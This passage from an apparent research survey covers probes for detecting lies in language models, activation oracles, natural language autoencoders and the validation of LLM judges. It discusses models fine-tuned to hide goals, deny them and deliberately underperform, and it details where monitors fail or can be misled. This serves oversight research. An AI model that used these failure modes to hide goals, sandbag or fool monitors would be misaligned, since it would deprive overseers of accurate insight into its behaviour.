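A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate per step may still raise too many alarms. Over a run of about 30 steps, an honest agent would have a 26% chance of triggering at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives, so the rate could be higher on other data. The best design also varied by model. The linear probe was the best of the four designs on Nemotron-3 Ultra but caught only 16.4% of side-task steps on Kimi K3.

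### Lies that only the model could reveal

In SHADE-Arena, a careful reader could in principle spot the side task in the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a test that used elicited belief as the ground truth. They asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions that got the same answer every time. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer, and kept the replies that followed the hint without mentioning it. They also removed the model's reasoning, so a reader could not tell from the visible answer whether the model believed it.

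With its threshold set for 5% false positives on held-out honest transcripts, the transformer probe caught 53% to 97% of these lies and wrongly flagged at most 7% of honest answers on seven of the nine models. The linear probe and the simple neural network caught no more than 42% on any model. On Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, which use the fewest parameters per token of the nine, the transformer probe wrongly flagged at least 20% of honest answers. The results on the other seven are encouraging because the probes were trained almost entirely on text by other models, with labels based on the context rather than on elicited beliefs.

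A further test used eight models that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. On these models, the transformer probe detected lies about as well as asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the direct question. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies and the direct question caught 39%.

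A probe that detects conflict between what a model believes and what it says gives no signal when the model believes its own statement. One of the fine-tuned models steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider when its prompt said they had an enterprise account, but behaved normally when it said they had a free one. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free setting, the model in some sense believes it doesn't have the goal.

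Beliefs can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. The probe's output tracked whichever answer the model settled on. If a user talks a model into a falsehood, such a probe may therefore classify the new answer as sincere.

This makes some failures hard to interpret. Another fine-tuned model deliberately did badly on mathematics, and the transformer probe caught only 5% of its denials at a 2% false positive rate. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, caught 6%. When the researchers put an example of the model's own bad mathematics earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The example may have made the model aware of a goal it hadn't believed it had, or it may have made an existing lie easier to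 detect.

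## Explanations of activations written by language models

A probe measures only what its labels define, so it is of little use to someone who doesn't know what a model might be hiding. Language models can instead describe a network's internals in words. These descriptions may include something that nobody thought to look for, but they are harder to check than a probe's score.

### Labelling features

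A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a much longer list of numbers, almost all of which are zero for any given vector. Each position in the list is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, such as legal language.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers give a language model the passages where a feature's value is highest and ask it to explain what activates the feature. A second language model then uses the explanation to predict how the feature behaves on test passages. Researchers give the explanation a higher score when these predictions are more accurate.

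In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the second model predicts the feature's value on every token. The score is the correlation between the true values a and the predicted values p over all tokens, where ā and p̄ are their averages:

r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² )

The correlation r is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the model has to predict only the pattern of activity, not its scale.

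Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token, so many researchers use yes-or-no tests. In detection, the second model reads a passage and decides whether it activates the feature. In fuzzing, some of the tokens have marks around them, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A common score for both tests is

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

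Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, regardless of how many of the passages activate the feature. Youden's J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so either can be calculated from the other.

### Features of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high average score is evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts that the network learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token was repeated. They then used Llama-3.1-70B to explain 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and to do the fuzzing test.

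On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing AUROCs for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

The likely reason is that random layers still turn the same word into similar vectors each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds only to the word "serendipitous". The explanation "the word 'serendipitous'" would be correct and would predict the feature perfectly, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the randomised models, features tended to respond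 to only one or a few tokens.

The researchers limit their claim to average scores in "many settings". They accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and they cite two earlier results in which trained and random networks differed. In one, explanation scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In the other, autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. The researchers' own result shows that a high average score can come entirely from features too simple to be worth labelling, though it doesn't show that the labels are wrong. They therefore recommend scoring a randomised network alongside the trained one.

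### Scores that need no explanation

Sometimes a scorer doesn't need the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The runs come from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, and this fault is in how the site's software places the marks.

In a passage that activates the feature, the software marks every token whose value is at least 30% of the passage's highest. A passage that doesn't activate the feature has no such tokens, so the software marks an arbitrary set, whose size is based on the average number of tokens with any activity in the activating passages. That number includes tokens below the 30% threshold, so the non-activating passages get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

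Suppose a feature responds to words about the sea. In "The old ship left the harbour at dawn", its values are 10 on "ship", 7 on "harbour", 2 on "left" and 1 on "dawn". Only "ship" and "harbour" reach 30% of 10, so the passage gets two marks. Each non-activating passage gets as many marks as the average number of tokens with any activity in the activating passages. This passage has four such tokens, and if the others also average four, every non-activating passage gets four marks. "She paid the bill and closed the account" might be marked on "paid", "bill", "closed" and "account". A program that answers "no" whenever a passage has four marks gets both passages right without using any information about what the feature responds to.

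On the real runs, this counting rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Chen supplied it with the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A version that used only the marks in each run scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Chen reconstructed the marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. The reconstruction also reproduces the stored order of the test items, which suggests that it is accurate.

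Simulation has a similar problem. Neuronpedia stores passages of 17 tokens, and 91.3% of the activating ones have their highest value on the ninth token, because the software cuts each passage around the peak. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.732.

None of this shows that the language models used the shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the items so that the marks followed the same pattern in both kinds of passage, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499. The score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two original scorers, changed by 0.001, so it hadn't relied on the count. The other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the marks' position. It accepted activating passages 24 points less often when the central token had no mark, while Llama's difference was about 4 points and could be chance. Chen couldn't run Gemini 2.0 Flash on the rebuilt items because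 Google has retired it.

A fairer test uses passages cut at random places and compares real explanations with ones shuffled between features. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between listed options instead of writing text, had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations of 49 features and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models therefore used the explanations. However, this control wouldn't expose the problem Heap and colleagues found, because a correct explanation of an untrained network's feature should also beat a shuffled one.

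People mostly use these scores to rank features or autoencoders, and a shortcut that raises every score equally wouldn't change the order. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages and on the randomly cut ones had a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test Chen had planned in advance did not show that the shortcut reordered the features. In the one published comparison of autoencoders that Chen could rescore, removing the mark cues changed the gap by 0.004, compared with a published gap of 0.03. Chen concludes that one can learn little about an explanation from the level of its score, but that nobody has shown the published rankings to be wrong. The evidence that they are right is also weak. When Chen deliberately added a position cue for half the features, the planned test missed it in all 200 trials.

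### Asking questions about an activation

A feature's label summarises many passages, whereas an activation verbaliser describes the activations from one text, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know about a suspicious answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers that answer questions about activations.

The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, the model under study. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's own processing, the program adds each of the target's vectors v to the oracle's vector h at the matching placeholder:

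new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h has length 50 and v has length 400, the program shrinks v to length 50 before adding it. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's vector but not its size. It then answers the question as any chatbot would, but without the target's text in its input.

The training data consist of about a million examples with known answers, of three kinds:

- questions about the target's system prompt, such as what tone it asks for
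- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to predict the words just before or after the place where the activations came from

The third kind needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like.

An oracle that only reconstructed the target's text would do well on questions like these, so Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracle on information that isn't in the text. They used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Without the activations, its input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. The oracle therefore got some information about the word from the activations, but most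 of its answers were still wrong. The researchers warn that it often guesses, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

### How confident an oracle should be

Wrong answers do less harm if the auditor can tell which ones to distrust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of attaching a confidence to an oracle's answer in the secret-word game. They used four oracles and 6,000 questions for each combination of oracle and method. The methods were:

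- the probability that the oracle gives to the word it writes
- the share of 20 sampled answers that agree on the most common word
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is
- the probability that the oracle gives to "very high" when it has to choose one of five confidence labels
- the probability of the best word when the oracle scores all 20 possible words and nothing else

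In each cell of the table, the first figure is the calibration error and the second is the AUROC. The researchers calculated the calibration error by sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Confidence method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
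|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement of 20 samples | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Written number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Five labels | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Scoring the 20 words | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

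The written confidence score is not a useful guide to whether an answer is correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 21.7% of the time, which accounts for its calibration error of 0.783. On Qwen3.6-27B, the average score was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

A low calibration error isn't enough on its own. For the same Gemma oracle, the probability of the answer has the lowest calibration error in the table, 0.037, but its AUROC is only 0.666.

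Scoring the 20 words gave the best AUROC on every oracle and raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. When the oracles answered freely, their wrong answers were almost always generic, such as "secret" or "password", or empty. In a third to a half of these cases, the correct word still scored highest among the 20 words. The oracles' free answers therefore understate what they can extract from the activations.

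An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of 20 possibilities. The answer's probability and the agreement between samples can be computed without one, and their AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.91 are good enough to decide which answers to check first. The auditor may also pick the wrong layer. In a separate comparison of layers on Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through the network and 6% with those from halfway. Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer for three of their four oracles by checking which gave the most correct answers. An auditor can do that only with secrets that are already known.

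### Blind spots from training

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles were worse at reading a suspicious model after training on that model's own activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which each copy hid one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of the original model and of each copy. The results were clearest for copies that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the game. For these copies, the oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret.

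The loss was specific to the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. A plausible explanation is that traces of the secret word were present throughout the oracle's training but were irrelevant to the training answers, so the oracle learned to ignore them.

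The information did reach the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations identified the word far more often than chance. The probe may instead have detected which fine-tuned copy the activations came from, a weakness that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for their probes on the target models. Better evidence is that switching off the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the hidden word, which would be unlikely if the information were missing.

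The study covers one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse instead of giving hints. Still, it gives auditors a reason to prefer an oracle trained on the original model, the kind Karvonen and colleagues used, and not to treat an oracle's failure to reveal hidden information as evidence that there is none.

### Descriptions without a question

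An auditor has to know what to ask an oracle, and the question can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that needs no question. It trains two models together, both starting as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce h from that text alone. The reconstruction is poor if the text loses too much of the information in h.

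Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
2. The verbaliser then writes its own texts. Reinforcement learning rewards it for texts that lead to a small squared distance between h and the reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new texts.

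The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared distance from h to its reconstruction) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation)

The reconstruction score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always producing the mean, and 1 if it is perfect. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. When they included that stage, the researchers found little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely reduced the score.

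An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The researchers also edited a description of a half-finished poem, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme to match. The description must therefore have captured something that influenced the model's output.

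Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They took descriptions from 50 random tokens in each transcript and had a language model check whether any referred to an evaluation. It found such references in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned in its output that it was being tested. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both of the flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.

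Because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, false alarms can build up, as they do with repeated attacks. The researchers use the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. As expected, making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried.

### Whether the descriptions are true

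A good reconstruction can't show that a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with a consistent change of vocabulary. Suppose the verbaliser always swaps the words "dog" and "recipe", and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the activation. Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but the text now misleads a person reading it.

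Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, came close to producing such a system. In the first stage of training, they replaced Claude's sensible guesses with deliberately false ones. After the second stage, 99.3% of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible, but it still explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one. Most of the normal autoencoder's claims were implausible too, and the share that a Claude judge found plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

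This may be partly because each text ends by describing the last token, and even the false guesses usually quoted that token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on this final paragraph explained 67% of the variance. The rest of the text contributes little to reconstruction, so training does little to make it accurate. Zhang and Turner tested only a small, fairly old model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. Larger models seem to do better. Zhang and Turner report that for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details were.

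In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text the target had read. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support. It also includes autoencoders that the researchers retrained with Anthropic's method and others that they trained with their own method, Flow-NLA.

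| Target model | Released by Anthropic | Retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

For example, the source text for one description gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three different names, all wrong, but conveyed that the passage was about to reveal someone's real name.

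This may be why such descriptions are useful despite their errors. A language model that read only the descriptions from the released autoencoders picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Some "unsupported" claims may also be correct. When a model plans to rhyme with "rabbit", a description that mentions a rabbit correctly describes the activation, even though the word hasn't appeared yet. The invented names are still errors, though, and such planning probably doesn't account for most of a figure above 75%.

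It is less clear whether training makes the problem worse. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, and Zhang and Turner also found that plausibility fell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant on Claude models. The studies used different target models and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

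Flow-NLA changes what the verbaliser is rewarded for. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly narrows this to left or right. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the description doesn't improve the best single guess and earns no extra reward under the old reward. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has it remove the noise. Narrowing the direction to left or right helps with this task, so the verbaliser is rewarded for it. Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful for prediction and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported on every model.

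Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Both practices fit their data, but they could check only claims about the text. An auditor needs claims about what the model is thinking, and there is usually no known answer to check them against.

Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions help a reader pick out the true account of a conversation from similar false ones, in which a language model had changed one or two claims. A judge given shuffled evidence scores 0, and a perfect ranking scores 100%. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while the same model reading the conversations scored 92% to 100%. An activation oracle's answers did little better, at 19%. The descriptions were much better at showing which of several unrelated conversations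 an activation came from, so they capture the topic.

An auditor could learn facts like these by reading the conversation. Denamganaï therefore also tested for something the conversation doesn't reveal, which is whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Rerunning the model without the hint gave the ground truth. A linear probe could find this information in the activations of both models, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

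## How an instrument is validated

People can compare the output of a judge or an image detector with their own answer, which they can't do for a description of activations. Researchers therefore usually validate a judge by having people label a sample of items and reporting how often the judge gives the same label. This share, called raw agreement or exact match, is easy to compute but can be very misleading.

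### Agreement by chance

Suppose that people and a judge label the same 1,000 answers, and that harm is rare.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| People: harmless | 55 | 895 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They agree on 900 answers, or 90%. But the judge caught only 5 of the 50 harmful answers, and 55 of its 60 flags were wrong. Agreement is high only because both called nearly everything harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

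kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if both sides kept their totals but assigned the labels at random. By chance, both would label 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003 of the answers "harmful" and 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893 "harmless", so p_e is 0.896. Kappa is then 0.004 / 0.104, or about 0.04, which is barely better than chance. The safety team's judge from the start of the report agreed with people on 94% of answers, only four points more, but its kappa is 0.69, which is fairly good.

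Kappa also depends on how common harm is. If the team used its judge on traffic where 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, raw agreement would rise to about 95% while kappa would fall to about 0.25. Youden's J would stay at 0.76. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, which is a good reason to publish sensitivity and specificity as well.

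In the extreme case, people give every item the same label, and kappa can't distinguish good judges from bad ones. *Reliability without Validity* reports this problem in RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. The standard loading code always puts the better answer in position A, so the correct label is always "A" and every judge gets a kappa of 0. Randomising the positions gave kappas from 0.616 to 0.898.

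### What the 21-judge study adds

The same study tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. It compared single judgements with benchmark labels, measured consistency by repeating judgements, and checked for bias towards longer answers or answers in a particular position. The three benchmarks were MT-Bench, with 2,391 expert comparisons of chatbot answers, JudgeBench, with 350 items that have objectively correct labels, and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs.

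| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.65–0.96 | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 0.83–0.96 | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

The paper attributes the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but that can't explain most of the gap on MT-Bench. The labels there are A, B and tie, and the paper puts chance agreement at about a third. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the paper reports 0.48.

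The rest probably comes from ties. The paper's raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while its kappa seems to include them. Suppose people call a fifth of the pairs ties and the judge never does. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of the other pairs, it agrees on only 68% of all pairs, and kappa is about 0.47. The paper's warning about raw agreement still holds, because leaving out the closest cases also inflates a judge's score.

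The consistency test shows why repeatability isn't enough to validate a judge. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992, and also the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash was second-highest on both. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so a team that compared judges only on repeatability could choose one of the most biased.

Results on one benchmark also didn't carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. All 21 kappas on MT-Bench are close together, so small differences can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, Llama's kappa was only 0.283, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Swapping the order of the answers changed 7.7% of Llama's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench.

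The researchers recommend reporting kappa, testing both orders, repeating each judgement at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness. These benchmarks mostly concern answer quality, so a judge of harm would need its own benchmarks.

### Separating the item from the judge

When a judge gives a summary three out of five, the score depends on both the summary and how the judge uses the scale. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the two. In an exam, it estimates each student's ability along with the properties of each question. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) treats the text being graded as the student and each wording of the judge's prompt as a question.

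Each text has a hidden quality θ. Each wording has a discrimination α and a series of thresholds β, one for each step up the scale. The probability that the judge gives a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Suppose the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. If α is 2, a text of quality 1 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4, and a text of quality 0 has a 27% chance. If α is 0.5, the chances are 56% and 44%, so the score is much weaker evidence of which text is better.

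To fit the model, the researchers need only the judge's scores for the same texts under several wordings. They used the original prompt, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. All four share the same θ for each text, but each has its own α and β. The first phase needs no human labels and produces two figures:

- Prompt consistency shows whether a score means the same thing under each wording. For each wording, the researchers measure how much θ varies among texts with the same score, then compare this spread across the wordings. A variation of up to 10% passes.
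- Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. A value of 0.7, the pass mark, means that 70% of the variance reflects differences between texts and 30% is measurement error.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and generated images. No model passed both checks on every criterion. When the models gave a yes-or-no judgement on whether a dialogue reply was understandable, their marginal reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53. A finer scale can help, as when moving from three points to five raised GPT-4o's average on three other dialogue criteria from 0.71 to 0.92. Detailed instructions usually made the models less sensitive to wording.

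The second phase compares the judges with people. On images, marginal reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, but the correlation with human ratings was close to zero, so the judges were consistently measuring something other than what people meant by quality. On text, the correlations were 0.2 to 0.5. Choi and colleagues interpret this as the same construct on a different scale, and recommend rescaling the scores. That would correct a judge that is too generous or too strict, but stretching or shifting the scores would not raise a correlation as low as 0.2.

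In the first phase, whatever stays the same across the four wordings counts as signal. If a judge always rewards apologies, an apology raises θ under every wording, and the model treats the increase as real quality. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) treats judges as another source of variation, alongside items and changes to the input. Comparing judges can expose a bias that only one of them has, but not one they all share.

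### The case against judges, and the best reply

Choi and colleagues ask mainly whether a judge is consistent. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted judges too early because they paid too little attention to validity. Their paper examines four assumptions behind the use of judges.

Using a model as a judge assumes that it can stand in for human judgement. The evidence is usually a correlation with existing human scores, and it is only as good as those scores. One example is SummEval, a benchmark of human ratings of summaries. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5 using a written definition. Later papers that tested judges on SummEval changed the definition or left it out, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and graded summaries singly or in pairs. With these differences, a high correlation doesn't show that the judge and the annotators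 rated the same thing.

Researchers also assume that language models are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models used as judges replace the prompt's criteria with their own and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. A judge's explanation may sound convincing, but the studies they reviewed didn't test whether it reflected how the judge reached its verdict.

The third assumption is that judges scale well. According to the paper, related models now write training data, label it and grade the result, so a preference they share can raise the score without improving the property it is meant to measure.

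The last assumption is that judges save money. The paper compares them to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that researchers welcomed as a cheap source of labels before its data quality declined. The argument mostly concerns the wider consequences of relying on judges, including lost work and energy use, and has less bearing on whether a particular score is accurate.

An instrument can be wrong about many individual items and still be good enough for ranking or screening. For example, a judge that is equally harsh on every system gives wrong scores but still ranks the systems correctly. In research on search engines, *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that the ranking of search systems stayed fairly stable even when the labels for individual documents differed sharply. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025)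 warns that a high rank correlation is easy to get when the systems differ widely in quality, and that it can hide a failure to tell the best ones apart.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested the reply with current judges. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, and had five judges decide each comparison with the answers in both orders. The comparisons covered nine chatbots in 33 pairings, and the human votes had a statistically clear winner in 23 of them.

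Kendall's tau in the table compares the judge's ranking of the nine chatbots with the human ranking. It is the share of pairs of chatbots that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column shows how many of the 23 pairings had a clear winner according to the judge, and how often the human result had the same winner.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's tau | Winner matched the human one |
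|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 7 of 14 |

The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Haiku support the reply. Their agreement with individual votes was low, but they put 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the human order. With samples of 25 verdicts, they reliably found the human winner in 22 of the 23 pairings, while the human votes needed larger samples in eight. GPT-6 Luna put 15 pairs in the wrong order, and in 16 of the 23 pairings it didn't reliably find the human winner at any sample size tested. Luna's verdicts would be a poor substitute for the human votes, but because those votes record preferences, the verdicts may not be worse in any other sense.

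A flawed judge can therefore still rank systems correctly, but it takes human labels to find out which judges do. Ranking is most likely to fail when a judge is more lenient towards some systems than others. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favoured their own provider's chatbots more than the voters did, and leniency towards stories could distort a safety ranking in the same way.

Screening has different requirements. A judge that wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers may be a good first filter if it misses almost no harmful ones and people review what it flags. To find out what it misses, someone has to label some of the unflagged answers, as Timm and colleagues did in their audit.

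### When the judges agree with each other

A team without human labels may use several models as judges and trust their verdict when they agree. Agreement is strong evidence only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine models from seven families made different mistakes. Each model classified whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

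If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

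Using better models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, combined GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. On RewardBench, their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote on those pairs was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

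Adding weaker open models made the errors less correlated and raised majority accuracy on the safety pairs to 71.3%. On RewardBench, however, the three frontier judges did better without them.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If three judges are each 92% accurate and 3% of the labels are wrong, more than a third of each judge's apparent errors could be correct answers that all three gave. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation. But they tested weaker judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the frontier figure may be more sensitive to label errors.

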